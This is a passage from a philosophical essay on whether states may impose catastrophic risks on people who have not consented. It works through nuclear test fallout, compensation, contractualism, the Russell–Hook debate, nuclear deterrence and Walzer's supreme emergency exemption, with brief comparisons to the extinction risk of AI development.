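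Strontium-90 caused more public alarm. It behaves like calcium, so it passes from milk into bones and teeth, and it has no natural background level that would mask it. Starting in 1959, researchers in St. Louis collected baby teeth and measured the strontium-90 in them.

Edward Teller and the physicist Albert Latter defended the tests in *Our Nuclear Future* (1958). They compared the danger of worldwide fallout to that of being an ounce overweight or smoking one cigarette every two months. They also argued that the free world needed tests to keep ahead of the Soviet Union, and that further testing would produce "clean" bombs with little fallout. According to von Hippel, Teller had already used the promise of clean bombs to turn President Eisenhower against a test ban. Sakharov answered that even the cleanest hydrogen bomb releases neutrons that produce carbon-14.

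Sakharov also rejected the comparison with everyday risks. Cosmic rays give people a larger dose than tests do, but tests add hundreds of thousands of victims to those from natural causes, some of them in neutral countries and future generations. Two world wars, he noted, had added less than 10% to the century's death rate, and nobody thought that made war normal. Cars kill people too, but they also raise living standards, and careless drivers cause the accidents and answer for them in court. A test harms people every time, and "the crime cannot be punished" because nobody can prove which deaths it caused.

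Sakharov's contrast between nuclear tests and cars is weaker than he made it, because some traffic deaths in a country with millions of drivers are as predictable as deaths from a test. The stronger difference is that most people who live with traffic also benefit from it.

Teller and Latter were right about the size of the individual risk. By the National Academies' estimates, a dose of 1.25 millisieverts gives a person between a 1 in 16,000 and a 1 in 4,000 chance of getting cancer. Across the 3.2 billion people alive in 1963, that risk means 200,000 to 800,000 cases. Pauling and Sakharov were describing what a government did to all of those people, and their description was also accurate.

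Unlike smokers, children who drank milk containing strontium did not choose their risk. That difference matters, but it can't settle the dispute alone, because people also accept many tiny risks they never chose, such as smoke from a neighbour's chimney. If a one-in-10,000 risk to each person really did prevent a world war, many of those exposed might think it justified. This defence is much less convincing for AI, because Scott Aaronson's limit of a 2% risk of extinction is 80 to 320 times the cancer risk from fallout, which is too large to compare to smoking a cigarette every two months.

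The argument from freedom also depended on how much security each extra test added. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, believed that his tests were important for deterring the United States, just as Teller believed that American tests were important for deterring the Soviet Union. Each side's tests gave the other a reason to continue, so both programmes could spread fallout around the world without making either side safer.

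### The 1963 treaty and the threat to test again

The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing for nearly three years from November 1958, but the Soviets resumed in September 1961 and the Americans followed. In 1961 and 1962 they carried out 176 tests with a combined yield of 264 megatons. Sakharov told Khrushchev that not all of the large tests were necessary, and Khrushchev answered that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened. One Soviet test yielded 50 megatons, which would mean 500,000 victims by Sakharov's estimate of 10,000 per megaton.

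Talks on a complete ban stalled over how many inspections each side would allow. Sakharov then urged the Soviet leadership to accept a ban on tests everywhere except underground, and this time it listened. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended their tests in the air, under water and in space. Von Hippel also credits the Cuban Missile Crisis and worldwide protests over fallout for the treaty. France and China kept testing in the atmosphere and added another 31 megatons. Australia and New Zealand challenged the French tests at the World Court.

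After the treaty, the three states were able to keep developing nuclear weapons with far less fallout. Very large bombs were hard to test underground, but neither side turned out to need more 50-megaton tests. Much of the exposure in 1961 and 1962 would fail the just war condition of last resort, because the states had a less harmful way to stay armed.

The broader Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 also bans underground explosions. It has 188 signatories but has not entered into force, because nine states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and that it was unclear whether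 Trump meant explosions or missile flight tests. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) for *Experts* said that other countries would respond with their own tests and use them to catch up with American knowledge.

In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test in June 2020. Monitoring data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), which also reports that as of October the United States had threatened explosive tests but not carried any out. The United States has also blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to detect hidden tests (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). The Trump administration wants the United States and China to let each other visit their nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie (2026), *US and China discussing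 reciprocal nuclear site visits*. In November the United States launched an unarmed missile shortly before a summit with Russia and China. The Air Force said it had scheduled the launch years earlier (Cook, 2026, *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit*).

New underground tests would spread far less fallout than Bravo did. But testing "on an equal basis" repeats the old justification of matching a rival, and this time the rival may not have tested. If the United States set off an explosion because of a suspicion, it could start the round of testing that it says it is matching. Visits to the test sites would be a milder response and could help show whether the rival had tested.

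### When payment can replace consent

A state might admit that it needed the agreement of the people it exposed, and offer to pay them instead. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick considers three policies for acts that risk violating someone's rights. Society could ban such an act, allow it if whoever does it compensates those it harms, or allow it if that person compensates everyone it puts at risk.

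Nozick doubts that payment afterwards is always enough. If someone announces that he may break your arm next month, and will give you $2,000 if he does, you will probably spend the month afraid. Nozick thinks acts that frighten people this way are wrong even with full compensation. For other acts, he thinks compensation can replace consent only when asking first would be impossible or very costly.

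The Marshall Islanders were a small, known population that the United States governed and could reach by ship. By Nozick's reasoning, it had to ask for their consent, and no later payment could make up for failing to. A child in neutral Sweden is a harder case. The United States could not have negotiated with 3.2 billion people, and it could not have compensated just the ones it harmed, because nobody knows who they are. It could only have paid everyone, and no testing state offered anything like that. If compensation for a serious illness is $500,000 and the risk is one in 10,000, each person is owed $50, for a total of $160 billion.

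Nozick admits he cannot say how small a risk must be before it stops violating a right. People who think stealing a pin violates someone's rights cannot easily say that a small enough risk of death does not. This uncertainty affects the Swedish child's claim but not the islander's.

### Hansson's objection to a veto for everyone

Requiring everyone's consent for every risk, however small, leads to what Hansson calls a society of stalemates, because most large projects affect people who would refuse. A majority vote avoids this, but it is collective authorization rather than informed consent, because it binds the people who voted no. It is also hard to find everyone who is affected, and many of carbon-14's victims will not be born for thousands of years.

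The objection is strong against a veto over everyday activities but weaker against a veto over atmospheric tests, which only five states ever carried out and which the world has managed without since 1980. It hardly applies to the Marshall Islanders, because a few hundred people refusing to live under fallout would not have brought society to a halt. The United States could have held the test elsewhere or relocated the islanders with their agreement.

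In his own proposal, Hansson develops the idea that people may accept danger from each other as part of a fair system. A benefit to someone else is not enough to justify a risk, since that would let the many exploit the few. Drivers expose each other to risk through the same activity, but the exchange can also involve different activities. I may live near a factory whose products I never buy, while you live near one that makes things I use, and we can both benefit. Such a system could still benefit everyone a little while putting nearly all the danger on one class of workers, so Hansson allows a risk only if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

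Bravo clearly fails Hansson's criterion. The islanders suffered some of the worst exposure and had no comparable risk to impose in return. If American weapons protected them at all, they protected people in Chicago at least as well, and the tests harmed those people far less. The Swedish child might have gained more than she lost, if testing strengthened deterrence and deterrence prevented a third world war. But Hansson also requires that she receive a fair share of the advantages. Sweden had no say in the tests, and its children would have been better off still if the nuclear powers had tested underground.

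### Judging a risk before or after the harm

In moral philosophy, contractualists ask whether the rules we follow can be justified to each person they affect. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains T. M. Scanlon's version, in which an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject the principles that would permit it. Contractualists compare complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, so they would not kill one person to spare ten million people a slight discomfort.

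Contractualists disagree about when to measure a person's complaint against a risk. Johann Frick and others judge the risk by each person's prospects beforehand, so they discount the harm by that person's chance of suffering it. Their opponents judge it by the harm to whoever becomes the victim. If it is almost certain that someone will be killed, they give that person's complaint its full weight, even though nobody yet knows who it will be.

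Endörfer's example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm to debris from an aircraft. Ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. Air travel is plainly acceptable if we judge it by each person's prospects, because the risk to each is so small. If we judge it by the eventual victim's complaint instead, it is acceptable only if Jeb receives enough compensation, say $500,000. But before anyone is hurt, a guaranteed 50 cents is worth as much as a one-in-a-million chance of $500,000. The prospects view therefore can't explain why an airline should not give everyone 50 cents and leave Jeb with nothing more, a policy Endörfer calls callous.

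The prospects view would permit testing if it reduced an American's chance of dying in a nuclear war by more than it raised the Swedish child's chance of dying of cancer. The eventual-victim view starts instead from the fact that some such children would almost certainly die, and no payment compensates for death. Endörfer thinks this view can still allow a practice that prevents more deaths than it causes, as when ambulances ignore speed limits. So testing would have to prevent more deaths than the hundreds of thousands or more it caused, compared with the next best way of staying safe. That is hard to show for tests that could have taken place underground.

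The prospects view gives the clearer verdict for the Marshall Islander. The people of Rongelap faced a serious risk that the United States could have easily reduced by moving them with their agreement, so they could reasonably reject any rule that allowed the United States to leave them there. The eventual-victim view is harder to apply, because it gives full weight only to foreseeable harm, and the designers expected a much smaller explosion. Applying it requires treating Bravo as one of a long series of tests in which some serious mistake was likely. Frick also gives known individuals priority over unknown ones, which would favour the islander over the child. Rüger, another contractualist, finds that priority troubling and thinks Frick's argument for it is unsound.

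Extinction reverses this pattern. Suppose an AI project has a 2% chance of killing everyone. Because there is a 98% chance that it kills nobody, no victim is foreseeable in Endörfer's sense, and the eventual-victim view may discount everyone's complaint. On that view, fallout that is nearly certain to kill a small fraction of humanity could be more objectionable than a 2% risk of killing everyone. The prospects view ranks these risks correctly, since a 2% chance of death is much worse than the risk fallout imposed on the Swedish child.

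### What the victims received

In 1955 the United States gave Japan $2 million for the harm to its fishermen and fishing industry, without admitting legal liability. The Marshall Islanders waited much longer. An agreement that took effect in 1986 provided a $150 million fund and declared all claims settled. It also set up a Nuclear Claims Tribunal, which later awarded more than $2 billion, mostly for damage to land. The fund could not cover this, and the tribunal paid most of the awards for illness but less than 1% of the amount awarded for land.

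The tribunal addressed Sakharov's worry that nobody can prove what caused a particular death by listing diseases that radiation can cause and paying any islander who had one of them and had lived there during the tests. Some of the money went to people who would have fallen ill anyway, but those the tests had made ill did not have to prove it. The Swedish child received nothing, and the testing states could not have afforded to pay every cancer patient in the world on the same terms.

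No tribunal could compensate anyone after an extinction, so a state would have to pay everyone at risk in advance. If each life were valued at $500,000, the price Endörfer put on an arm, compensation for a 2% risk to eight billion people would come to $80 trillion, more than half of annual world economic output.

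## The Cold War argument over extinction and foreign domination

Preparing for nuclear war produced fallout, but the war itself might have killed everyone. From the 1950s, philosophers argued about whether a free state could justifiably risk that to avoid conquest by a totalitarian one. Arthur Compton thought Nazi slavery would be better than the end of humanity. Some of the philosophers also asked whether one country may make that choice for all the others, which Compton's remark does not address.

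### Russell and Hook

In 1958 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell and the American philosopher Sidney Hook argued in *The New Leader*, an American magazine, about whether to risk human extinction to avoid Communist rule. Hook opened with "Foreign Policy for Survival", which the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 6733* (2004) dates to 7 April. Russell replied in May, and the magazine printed Hook's answer directly after his reply. Russell held that Communist rule would be better than a war that might end the human race. Hook thought a free country should accept some risk of war rather than surrender. Both men restated their positions over the next few years, and much of their disagreement was about how likely each disaster was and whether people could recover from it.

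Russell thought nuclear war was likely. In February 1958, according to a news report that International Socialist Review (1958) reprinted, he gave humanity an even chance of lasting another 40 years. That is equivalent to a 1.7% chance of extinction every year, which would leave about an 18% chance of surviving a century. In *Has Man a Future?*, Russell (1961) wrote that American bombers had set off towards Russia after radar operators mistook flocks of birds, and once the moon, for missiles. He thought such a mistake was unlikely to start a war in any given month, but almost certain to start one over enough years. He thought people could recover from tyranny but not from extinction. Past tyrannies had all ended in reform or collapse, and "while men continue to exist, improvement is possible". He made the same argument to any Communist who would rather see the species die than see the West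 win.

In *Partisan Review*, Hook (1962) called it "patently absurd" to think that the only alternatives were nuclear war and surrender. He argued that the balance of terror could continue until both sides agreed to disarm under controls. He added that unilateral disarmament would not guarantee survival, because the West might end up "both Red and Dead".

Hook also doubted that a conquered world could free itself. Resistance to Hitler had depended on other countries that were still free or hostile to him. Hook argued that a Communist government with the only nuclear weapons left could order a community to hand over its resistance fighters and threaten to destroy it if it refused. The people who had urged disarmament would then have to urge obedience for the same reason.

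Humanity's survival past Russell's 40 years doesn't refute his estimate of an even chance. The philosopher Douglas Lackey makes a better criticism in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (1984), pointing out that Russell never considered whether war might be less likely if both sides' arsenals could survive a first strike. The collapse of Soviet rule between 1989 and 1991 supports Russell on the possibility of recovery. But the Soviet Union always had free and nuclear-armed rivals, so Hook's scenario never arose. A state that dominated the world through AI would be closer to that scenario, since it would have no such rivals and would need fewer soldiers and officials who might change sides.

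Russell had once recommended the opposite course. Lackey quotes an article from October 1945 in which Russell preferred "all the chaos of war conducted by means of atomic bombs" to universal domination by a government as evil as the Nazis. By 1948 he was arguing that a short war against the Soviet Union before it had the bomb would do less harm than a later war between two nuclear powers. This assumed that America could win quickly. When someone in an audience asked how he knew, he said that people who knew had told him. The United States had no more than 50 atomic bombs in 1948, and a 1949 American study found that even 100, all on target, would not stop the Red Army from moving west. Such a war would probably have killed huge numbers of Russians and still left Western Europe under Soviet occupation.

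### Countries that wanted no part in the quarrel

In his 1961 book, Russell also wrote that whatever right a country has to preserve its own form of government, it has no right to exterminate millions of people in countries that want to stay out of the quarrel. He asked how disliking Communism could entitle anyone to kill people in India and Africa "who wish only to be let alone", and whether democracy did not require their consent. Two years earlier he had compared the Cold War to a game in which two boys drive at each other to see who swerves first, except that the statesmen risk hundreds of millions of lives besides their own.

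Hook thought the West was defending "the freedom of people to choose their own way of life", including the freedom to say no to tyranny. Indians have that freedom too, and it would be strange to defend it by risking their lives against their will. Hook could reply that if the West fell, India would be next. That might be true, but it is a reason to ask the Indian government whether it would accept the risk in return for protection. India was a democracy and could have answered.

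### From "I would rather die" to "I may risk everyone's death"

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who had lived under the Nazis, did not think survival justified every sacrifice. Andren describes a 1956 radio speech in which Jaspers said that the atomic bomb had not ended war, as Korea and Indochina showed. Jaspers developed the speech into a 1958 book, in which he warned that the bomb could end human life and that totalitarian rule could end the freedom that makes life worth living. If bare survival is not the highest good, a free people might have to risk destruction rather than submit. Jaspers hoped that people would change morally before they faced that choice, because he doubted that clever policy alone could prevent atomic war.

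The claim that survival does not justify every sacrifice rules out giving up all freedom for a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction, but it doesn't establish how large a chance to accept. Someone could agree with Jaspers and still refuse to accept a 1% chance of extinction.

It also leaves open who may accept the risk. According to Worldview's *To the Summit-Reluctantly*, Hannah Arendt, who had been Jaspers's student, observed that a man may choose between liberty and death for himself but not for the whole human race. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) argues that even if every citizen would individually risk death, it does not follow that they would all risk dying together, because a soldier who is willing to die for a country usually assumes that the country will survive. Russell had made a similar point about Patrick Henry, the American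 revolutionary who demanded liberty or death. Henry's death could have helped to win liberty for other Americans, but no nuclear war could produce the liberty he wanted.

McMahan adds that the argument from liberty can favour survival. After a conquest, people who would rather die than live under Soviet rule could still choose death, but a nuclear war would also kill people who would rather live. This argument works only if the choice is between certain war and certain conquest. Most supporters of deterrence preferred a small chance of dying to a large chance of living under a dictatorship, and surrender would have overruled that preference.

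### Surrender also decides for others

Conquered people do not consent either. If the United States had disarmed and the Soviet Union had then taken over Western Europe, West Germans would have lost their freedom because of a decision in Washington. Their children would have had no say. Every policy exposed somebody to a grave danger they had not accepted, so a rule against exposing anyone to such danger without consent would have forbidden surrender as well as resistance.

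This defeats the idea that each person has a veto, but it does not make the two choices morally equivalent. A state that keeps weapons that could destroy the world helps to create that danger, whereas if it gives way, the conqueror carries out the conquest. McMahan rejects any form of this distinction that would excuse standing by while others come to harm, and a state also has special duties to its citizens and allies. Still, a state needs a stronger justification for creating a danger to outsiders than for failing to protect them from a danger someone else creates.

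Outsiders may also have less to gain from resistance. McMahan suggests that for many people, life under Soviet domination might have been no worse than the life they already had. He asks whether you would rather have been a dissident in Poland in the early 1980s or in Iran under the Shah, whom the United States supported. He admits that the claim is hard to substantiate, and Hungarians, whose uprising Soviet troops had crushed in 1956, might have disputed it. But a Kenyan farmer stood to lose as much as an American from extinction, and probably less from Soviet domination. A government that says it is choosing on the farmer's behalf should consider how much the farmer would lose under domination, which may be much less than the government would lose.

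### Whether extinction is a different kind of loss

In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the American journalist Jonathan Schell argued that extinction is more than a very large number of deaths. He called it a second death because it also destroys the future generations who would have followed the dead. After any other disaster, survivors can mourn and rebuild. Schell concluded that nobody has the right to gamble with extinction, even at low odds, because humanity would never get another chance.

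That conclusion is too strong. If we had to treat a small possibility of extinction as a certainty, almost any act would be forbidden, as Häggström's example of crossing a street shows. Surrender might carry some risk of extinction too, since a dominant Soviet Union could still have fought a nuclear war with China. Schell's argument gives a reason to weigh extinction very heavily, but it doesn't show which of two policies to choose when both risk extinction.

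McMahan thought Schell had not defended his main assumptions, and tried to defend them himself. The opposing view was that future generations would suffer under Soviet rule but lose nothing if they never existed, so people who accept the risk of extinction for themselves may also accept it for their descendants. McMahan answered with an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit. World domination would change which people met and when they had children, so eventually everyone alive would be someone who would not have existed without it. If their lives were worth living, they could not complain that domination had made them worse off.

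Most people in the distant future would therefore have no personal complaint against either outcome. McMahan thinks it is still better that they exist. He argues that if creating someone whose life will be miserable harms that person, then creating someone whose life will be good benefits them, and there is some moral reason to do so. Many philosophers reject this inference. Even without it, a state can't easily justify risking extinction to save distant generations from tyranny, unless the tyranny would last that long and make their lives not worth living.

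### Choosing without reliable probabilities

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, assumed that when an enormous harm and serious injustices are at stake, minimizing overall harm should normally override other moral considerations. He noted that even Robert Nozick, a strong defender of individual rights, allowed exceptions to prevent a catastrophe. If Kavka's assumption is right, a neutral country's refusal might not be decisive, though the harm to its people would still count toward the total.

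Kavka saw the choice between deterrence and unilateral disarmament as one between a smaller risk of nuclear war and a greater risk of a lesser disaster, domination by the rival. Nobody could measure either risk reliably. He proposed that when you can rank the disasters by severity and the risks by size, but have no reliable numbers, you should choose the policy with the lowest chance of any disaster. He called this the disaster avoidance principle and thought it favoured deterrence.

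The ranges below are invented, but they show how the principle works over 30 years, assuming that at most one of the disasters happens.

| Policy | Nuclear war | Domination by the rival | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 2–10% | 2–4% | 4–14% |
| Unilateral disarmament | 0–1% | 15–40% | 15–41% |

The highest total for deterrence is below the lowest for disarmament, so Kavka's principle favours deterrence wherever the true figures lie within these ranges. But the principle doesn't account for one disaster being much worse than the other. Compared with disarmament, deterrence adds between 1 and 10 percentage points to the risk of war and removes between 11 and 38 points from the risk of domination. Deterrence therefore does less expected harm throughout these ranges if war is less than 1.1 times as bad as domination, and disarmament does less if war is more than 38 times as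 bad. Between those ratios, the answer depends on the true figures. Compton's threshold implied that extinction was thousands of times as bad as Nazi rule, though not every nuclear war would cause extinction.

Suppose that domination would be a tenth as bad for a Kenyan as for an American, while war would be equally bad for both. For the Kenyan, disarmament is better throughout the ranges once war is 3.8 times as bad as domination would be for an American. If war is 20 times as bad, an American can still defend deterrence by pointing to the more favourable figures, but for the Kenyan, deterrence is worse on every figure in the table. They can agree on all the probabilities and still want different policies, so the American government cannot assume that Kenyans would accept a risk that its own citizens would accept.

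McMahan also doubts that the principle can work without numbers. Even if domination after disarmament is likelier than war under deterrence, the rankings alone don't show which policy has the lower total unless war after disarmament is also at least as likely as domination under deterrence. The table doesn't meet that second condition, so only the ranges show which total is lower. Stefánsson likewise notes in *Catastrophic Risk* that the rational response to a catastrophic risk may depend on whether people have measured probabilities, only comparisons, or neither.

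McMahan would prefer the policy with the lower chance of the worse disaster, unless it raises the chance of the lesser one by significantly more. Under that rule, deterrence could be the better choice on the table's figures, because disarmament adds more to the risk of domination than it removes from the risk of war. But McMahan believed that war under deterrence was more likely than the table assumes, and that strong non-nuclear defences could discourage conquest. He conceded that choosing deterrence might be rational if disarmament made domination almost certain. Kavka conceded that if war under deterrence were likely, limiting the damage would matter more than trying to avoid every disaster. Much of their disagreement is therefore about the Soviet Union and the reliability of deterrence.

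Lackey compared the number of deaths and, as he recalls in *Immoral Risks*, concluded that deterrence was justified only if it made a two-sided nuclear war less than one-fifteenth as likely as a one-sided nuclear attack would be after disarmament. If the chance of a one-sided attack was 30%, deterrence would have to keep the chance of a two-sided war below 2%. He did not believe it could, so he favoured disarmament. The calculation leaves out the loss of freedom if the West surrendered to a threat alone, which was much of what Hook feared.

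In *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty*, the philosopher Robert Goodin reaches the same conclusion without estimating probabilities. He argues that a state should not stake so much on odds it cannot know, and should make the worst outcome impossible. Two countries can't fight a nuclear war with each other if one of them has no nuclear weapons, but a one-sided attack or a nuclear war between other countries would still be possible.

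McMahan thought that a third option might be better than either disarmament or the existing arsenals, although both sides sometimes wrote as though those were the only choices. He claimed only that disarmament was better than the policy of the time. As an alternative he suggested "minimal deterrence", the smallest arsenal that would reliably deter a nuclear attack. A smaller arsenal would make extinction less likely if war came, and need not make conquest more likely if it could survive a first strike. Outsiders could then object to every warhead beyond that minimum, even if they feared Soviet rule as much as Hook did.

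## Nuclear deterrence and the supreme emergency exemption

The United States and the Soviet Union relied on deterrence instead of disarming. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to destroy the attacker's country in return. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. Each directs its threat at particular rivals, but a nuclear war would also kill people in countries that nobody was threatening.

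### How protecting one state endangers the others

Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, summarizes the case for nuclear weapons before arguing against it. A state may start a conventional war in the hope of winning, but it can't hope to gain from a war that destroys its own cities. The fear that its victim might strike back is enough to deter it. Kenneth Waltz, a leading defender of this view, thought that leaders stop taking risks when they have to ask whether they will lose two cities or ten.

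The threat works only if the weapons are ready for use, and that creates a danger of accidents. In 1995 Russia activated the briefcases its leaders use to order a nuclear strike, after its radar detected a research rocket launched from Norway. Each side in a crisis may also deliberately raise the danger to make the other back down, and then lose control. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two. Rendall thinks 1% a year is a reasonable guess for the average risk during the Cold War. At that rate, the chance of a nuclear war passes 50% after 69 years.

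Smoke from cities burning in a major nuclear war could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, most through famine. The figure depends on how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, which is uncertain. In *Nuclear Deterrence*, Rendall (2021) concludes that most of the damage from a major nuclear war would fall on third parties, including people in neutral countries and, above all, future generations.

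Deterrence may therefore wrong people in three ways. A government that really means to retaliate intends to kill civilians in the rival country. It also uses those civilians as hostages for their leaders' good behaviour, and it exposes people elsewhere to the risk of a war over a quarrel that isn't theirs. These wrongs don't always occur together. If a president secretly decided never to retaliate, the intention to kill civilians would be gone, but an accident could still start a war that starved people in Brazil.

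### Hostages and murderous intentions

The American theologian Paul Ramsey compared nuclear deterrence to preventing traffic deaths over a holiday weekend by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. Ramsey thought this would be wrong even if it prevented every death, because it would use the babies merely as a means of restraining the drivers.

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the American political philosopher Michael Walzer (1977) finds two faults with comparing nuclear deterrence to tying babies to car bumpers to make people drive carefully. The babies would be traumatized, whereas most people living under a nuclear threat hardly notice it. Deterrence also depends on crews trained and ready to kill millions, while no driver plans to kill a baby. Walzer instead compares deterrence to a state preventing murder by threatening to kill every murderer's family and friends, which he considers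 immoral even if the police never have to kill anyone.

In Walzer's comparison, the intention behind deterrence makes it wrong. This explains the complaint of civilians in Moscow better than that of Brazilians, because nobody threatened Brazil in order to restrain the Soviet Union. Brazilians were more like pedestrians beside Ramsey's road, who complained that the traffic endangered them.

It seems obvious that intending to do something wrong is itself wrong. A man who resolves to shoot his neighbour at the next insult is a bad man, even if the neighbour stays polite. But Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, argued that deterrence can be an exception. He imagined a nation in the following situation:

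- It can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by really intending to retaliate against innocent people, because its rival would discover a bluff.
- The intention would very likely prevent the attack.
- Retaliation would do an enormous amount of harm, but not much more than the attack itself.
- If the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong.

In this situation, forming the intention probably prevents a disaster without killing anyone. Kavka concluded that forming it is right, even though acting on it would be wrong. Unlike other intentions, which usually matter because of the acts they lead to, a deterrent intention matters because of its effect on the rival, and if it succeeds, the act never happens.

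This leads to a second paradox, that a good and rational person who knows retaliation would be wrong can't sincerely intend it, and is "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". A government can get around this by drilling its crews to obey at once. Walzer adds that giving the decision to a computer would not help, because the people who designed the system would still be responsible for what it did.

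For outsiders, the most important of Kavka's conditions is the limit on the harm that retaliation would do. In Kavka's example, retaliation would kill many people in other nations and might create enough fallout to destroy the human race. If that is a serious possibility, retaliation could do far more harm than the attack, and the argument no longer shows that the intention to retaliate is right. At most, it supports an arsenal that could devastate a rival but could not end humanity.

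Real deterrence may not need a firm intention. The philosopher David Lewis agreed with Kavka but warned in *Devil's Bargains* that not every case of deterrence is paradoxical. The strategist Bernard Brodie thought merely having the weapons was "quite enough" to deter. Walzer replied that people are responsible for the threats they live by, even unspoken ones.

In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan rejects the argument from wrongful intentions, although he thinks there are strong moral arguments against deterrence. Bass (2020) reports in *Just and Unjust Proliferation* that McMahan proposed an objection that gives weight to how likely a state is to use the weapons. That objection is closer to the outsiders' complaint, which stands even if Kavka is right about intentions.

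John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez defended an absolute prohibition in their 1987 book *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism*. They held that nobody may ever intend to kill innocent people, and that a conditional intention is still an intention. The West therefore had to give up its deterrent, alone if necessary, even if Soviet domination followed. They also argued that weighing the two disasters could not justify deterrence, because there is no common scale for lost liberty and mass death. Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), asked whether any morally permissible use of nuclear weapons would be large enough to deter an enemy.

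Kavka pointed out that a ban on killing the innocent does not by itself rule out deterrence, which may carry only a small risk of killing them. To rule it out, the ban must also cover intending to kill innocent people or risking their deaths. A ban on deliberately risking innocent deaths would protect outsiders, but taken literally it would also forbid driving.

### Britain from 1940 to 1942

Walzer thought the rules protecting civilians could be overridden in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind", such as the enslavement or massacre of a people. Even then, a community may attack innocent people only if it has no other way of fighting and winning.

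In Walzer's view, Britain met both tests between the fall of France in summer 1940 and summer 1942. German armies were winning everywhere, and Britain could attack Germany only with bombers, which flew at night and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a fairly large city. A 1941 study found that only a third of the aircraft that managed to attack their target dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. British leaders therefore decided to bomb cities. Walzer thinks they could justify this if a Nazi victory would otherwise have been much more likely, though he admits he doesn't know the probabilities.

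Walzer still calls Britain's bombing of German cities a crime, because British leaders overrode rights that the victims kept even in the emergency. By July 1942 Churchill acknowledged that Soviet resistance and American help had opened up other ways to win. Yet Britain bombed cities until the spring of 1945, and most of the civilians killed in the raids died after the emergency was over. For the Manhattan Project's scientists, Walzer dates the end of the emergency to November 1944, when they learned how little progress Germany had made towards a bomb. The Trinity test took place eight months later.

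Walzer is unsure why a community in a supreme emergency may kill innocent people to survive when an individual may not. The reason may be that saving a nation can justify violating the rights of a smaller, limited number of people. He doubts this, because large nations would then have more rights than small ones. He prefers the explanation that a world in which whole peoples are enslaved or massacred would be unbearable. Neither reason supports a state that risks human extinction, because it endangers more individuals than it protects and puts all other peoples at risk as well.

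### An emergency that does not end

Walzer then applied the idea to the Cold War. A state can't defend itself against a nuclear attack, only threaten to retaliate, so "Supreme emergency has become a permanent condition." He thought deterrence was immoral but perhaps necessary for the time being, because he saw no other practical way of preventing both nuclear war and foreign domination.

Walzer's defence of deterrence loosens both of his tests for a supreme emergency, which concern how close the danger is and how serious it is. Britain in 1940 faced an enemy that had just conquered France, whereas a nuclear state faces a possible attack on any day for as long as its rival has the bomb. Walzer's defence of bombing German cities also depended on the special evil of Nazism, while his defence of deterrence requires only that surrender would end a country's independence. The exemption for deterrence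 does cover a threat instead of actual killing. This matters to the rival's civilians, but people in other countries face the risk of accidents for as long as the threat lasts.

A supreme emergency exemption that applies every day for decades is hard to distinguish from a rule, and any government can claim it. In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, Waldron (2020) raises the possibility that our enemies could use the idea too. He reads Walzer as considering what happens when the stakes are too high for ordinary restraints to hold, not proposing a change to the laws of war. Bass finds supreme emergency and self-defence the two most convincing arguments for acquiring nuclear weapons, but thinks most people who use the supreme emergency argument don't stay within its limits.

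Walzer responds to the objection that the exemption becomes permanent by arguing that a state relying on it has a duty to escape it. The state must take opportunities to replace deterrence with something better, even at some risk to itself. *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund, 2011) defends the exemption as tightly limited.

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, also accepted the exemption, but only for a short period. He thought it might cover British bombing until, at the latest, the German defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943, and he denied that it covered Hiroshima. Yet he thought liberal peoples could keep some nuclear weapons to deter aggressive states. T. E. Doyle finds this position much less carefully developed than the rest of Rawls's theory.

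Bass offers a stricter standard, under which the least bad nuclear state would face a radical enemy, have exhausted other reasonable options, answer to its own people, avoid blackmail and destabilizing weapons, and work to disarm quickly. Critics can check these specific conditions, but the endangered state still decides whether it has met them, and it has a strong incentive to decide that it has.

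### Neutral countries

The bombing of German cities harmed an enemy's civilians. Walzer discusses neutral countries separately, and his two examples of these are closer to the position of outsiders.

In August 1914 Germany invaded neutral Belgium to attack France. The German chancellor admitted that this broke international law, promised to make good the wrong after the war, and pleaded that "necessity knows no law". Walzer replies that Germany had other ways to defend itself and wasn't fighting for its survival. In his view, it sacrificed the Belgians to improve its odds of a quick victory.

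Norway is a harder case because Britain had a better cause. In the winter of 1939–40, German ships carried iron ore through Norwegian waters, and Churchill wanted to mine those waters even if it drew Norway into the war. He argued that Britain was fighting for the freedom of small countries, so "small nations must not tie our hands". Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940. Germany invaded the next day and occupied Norway for the rest of the war.

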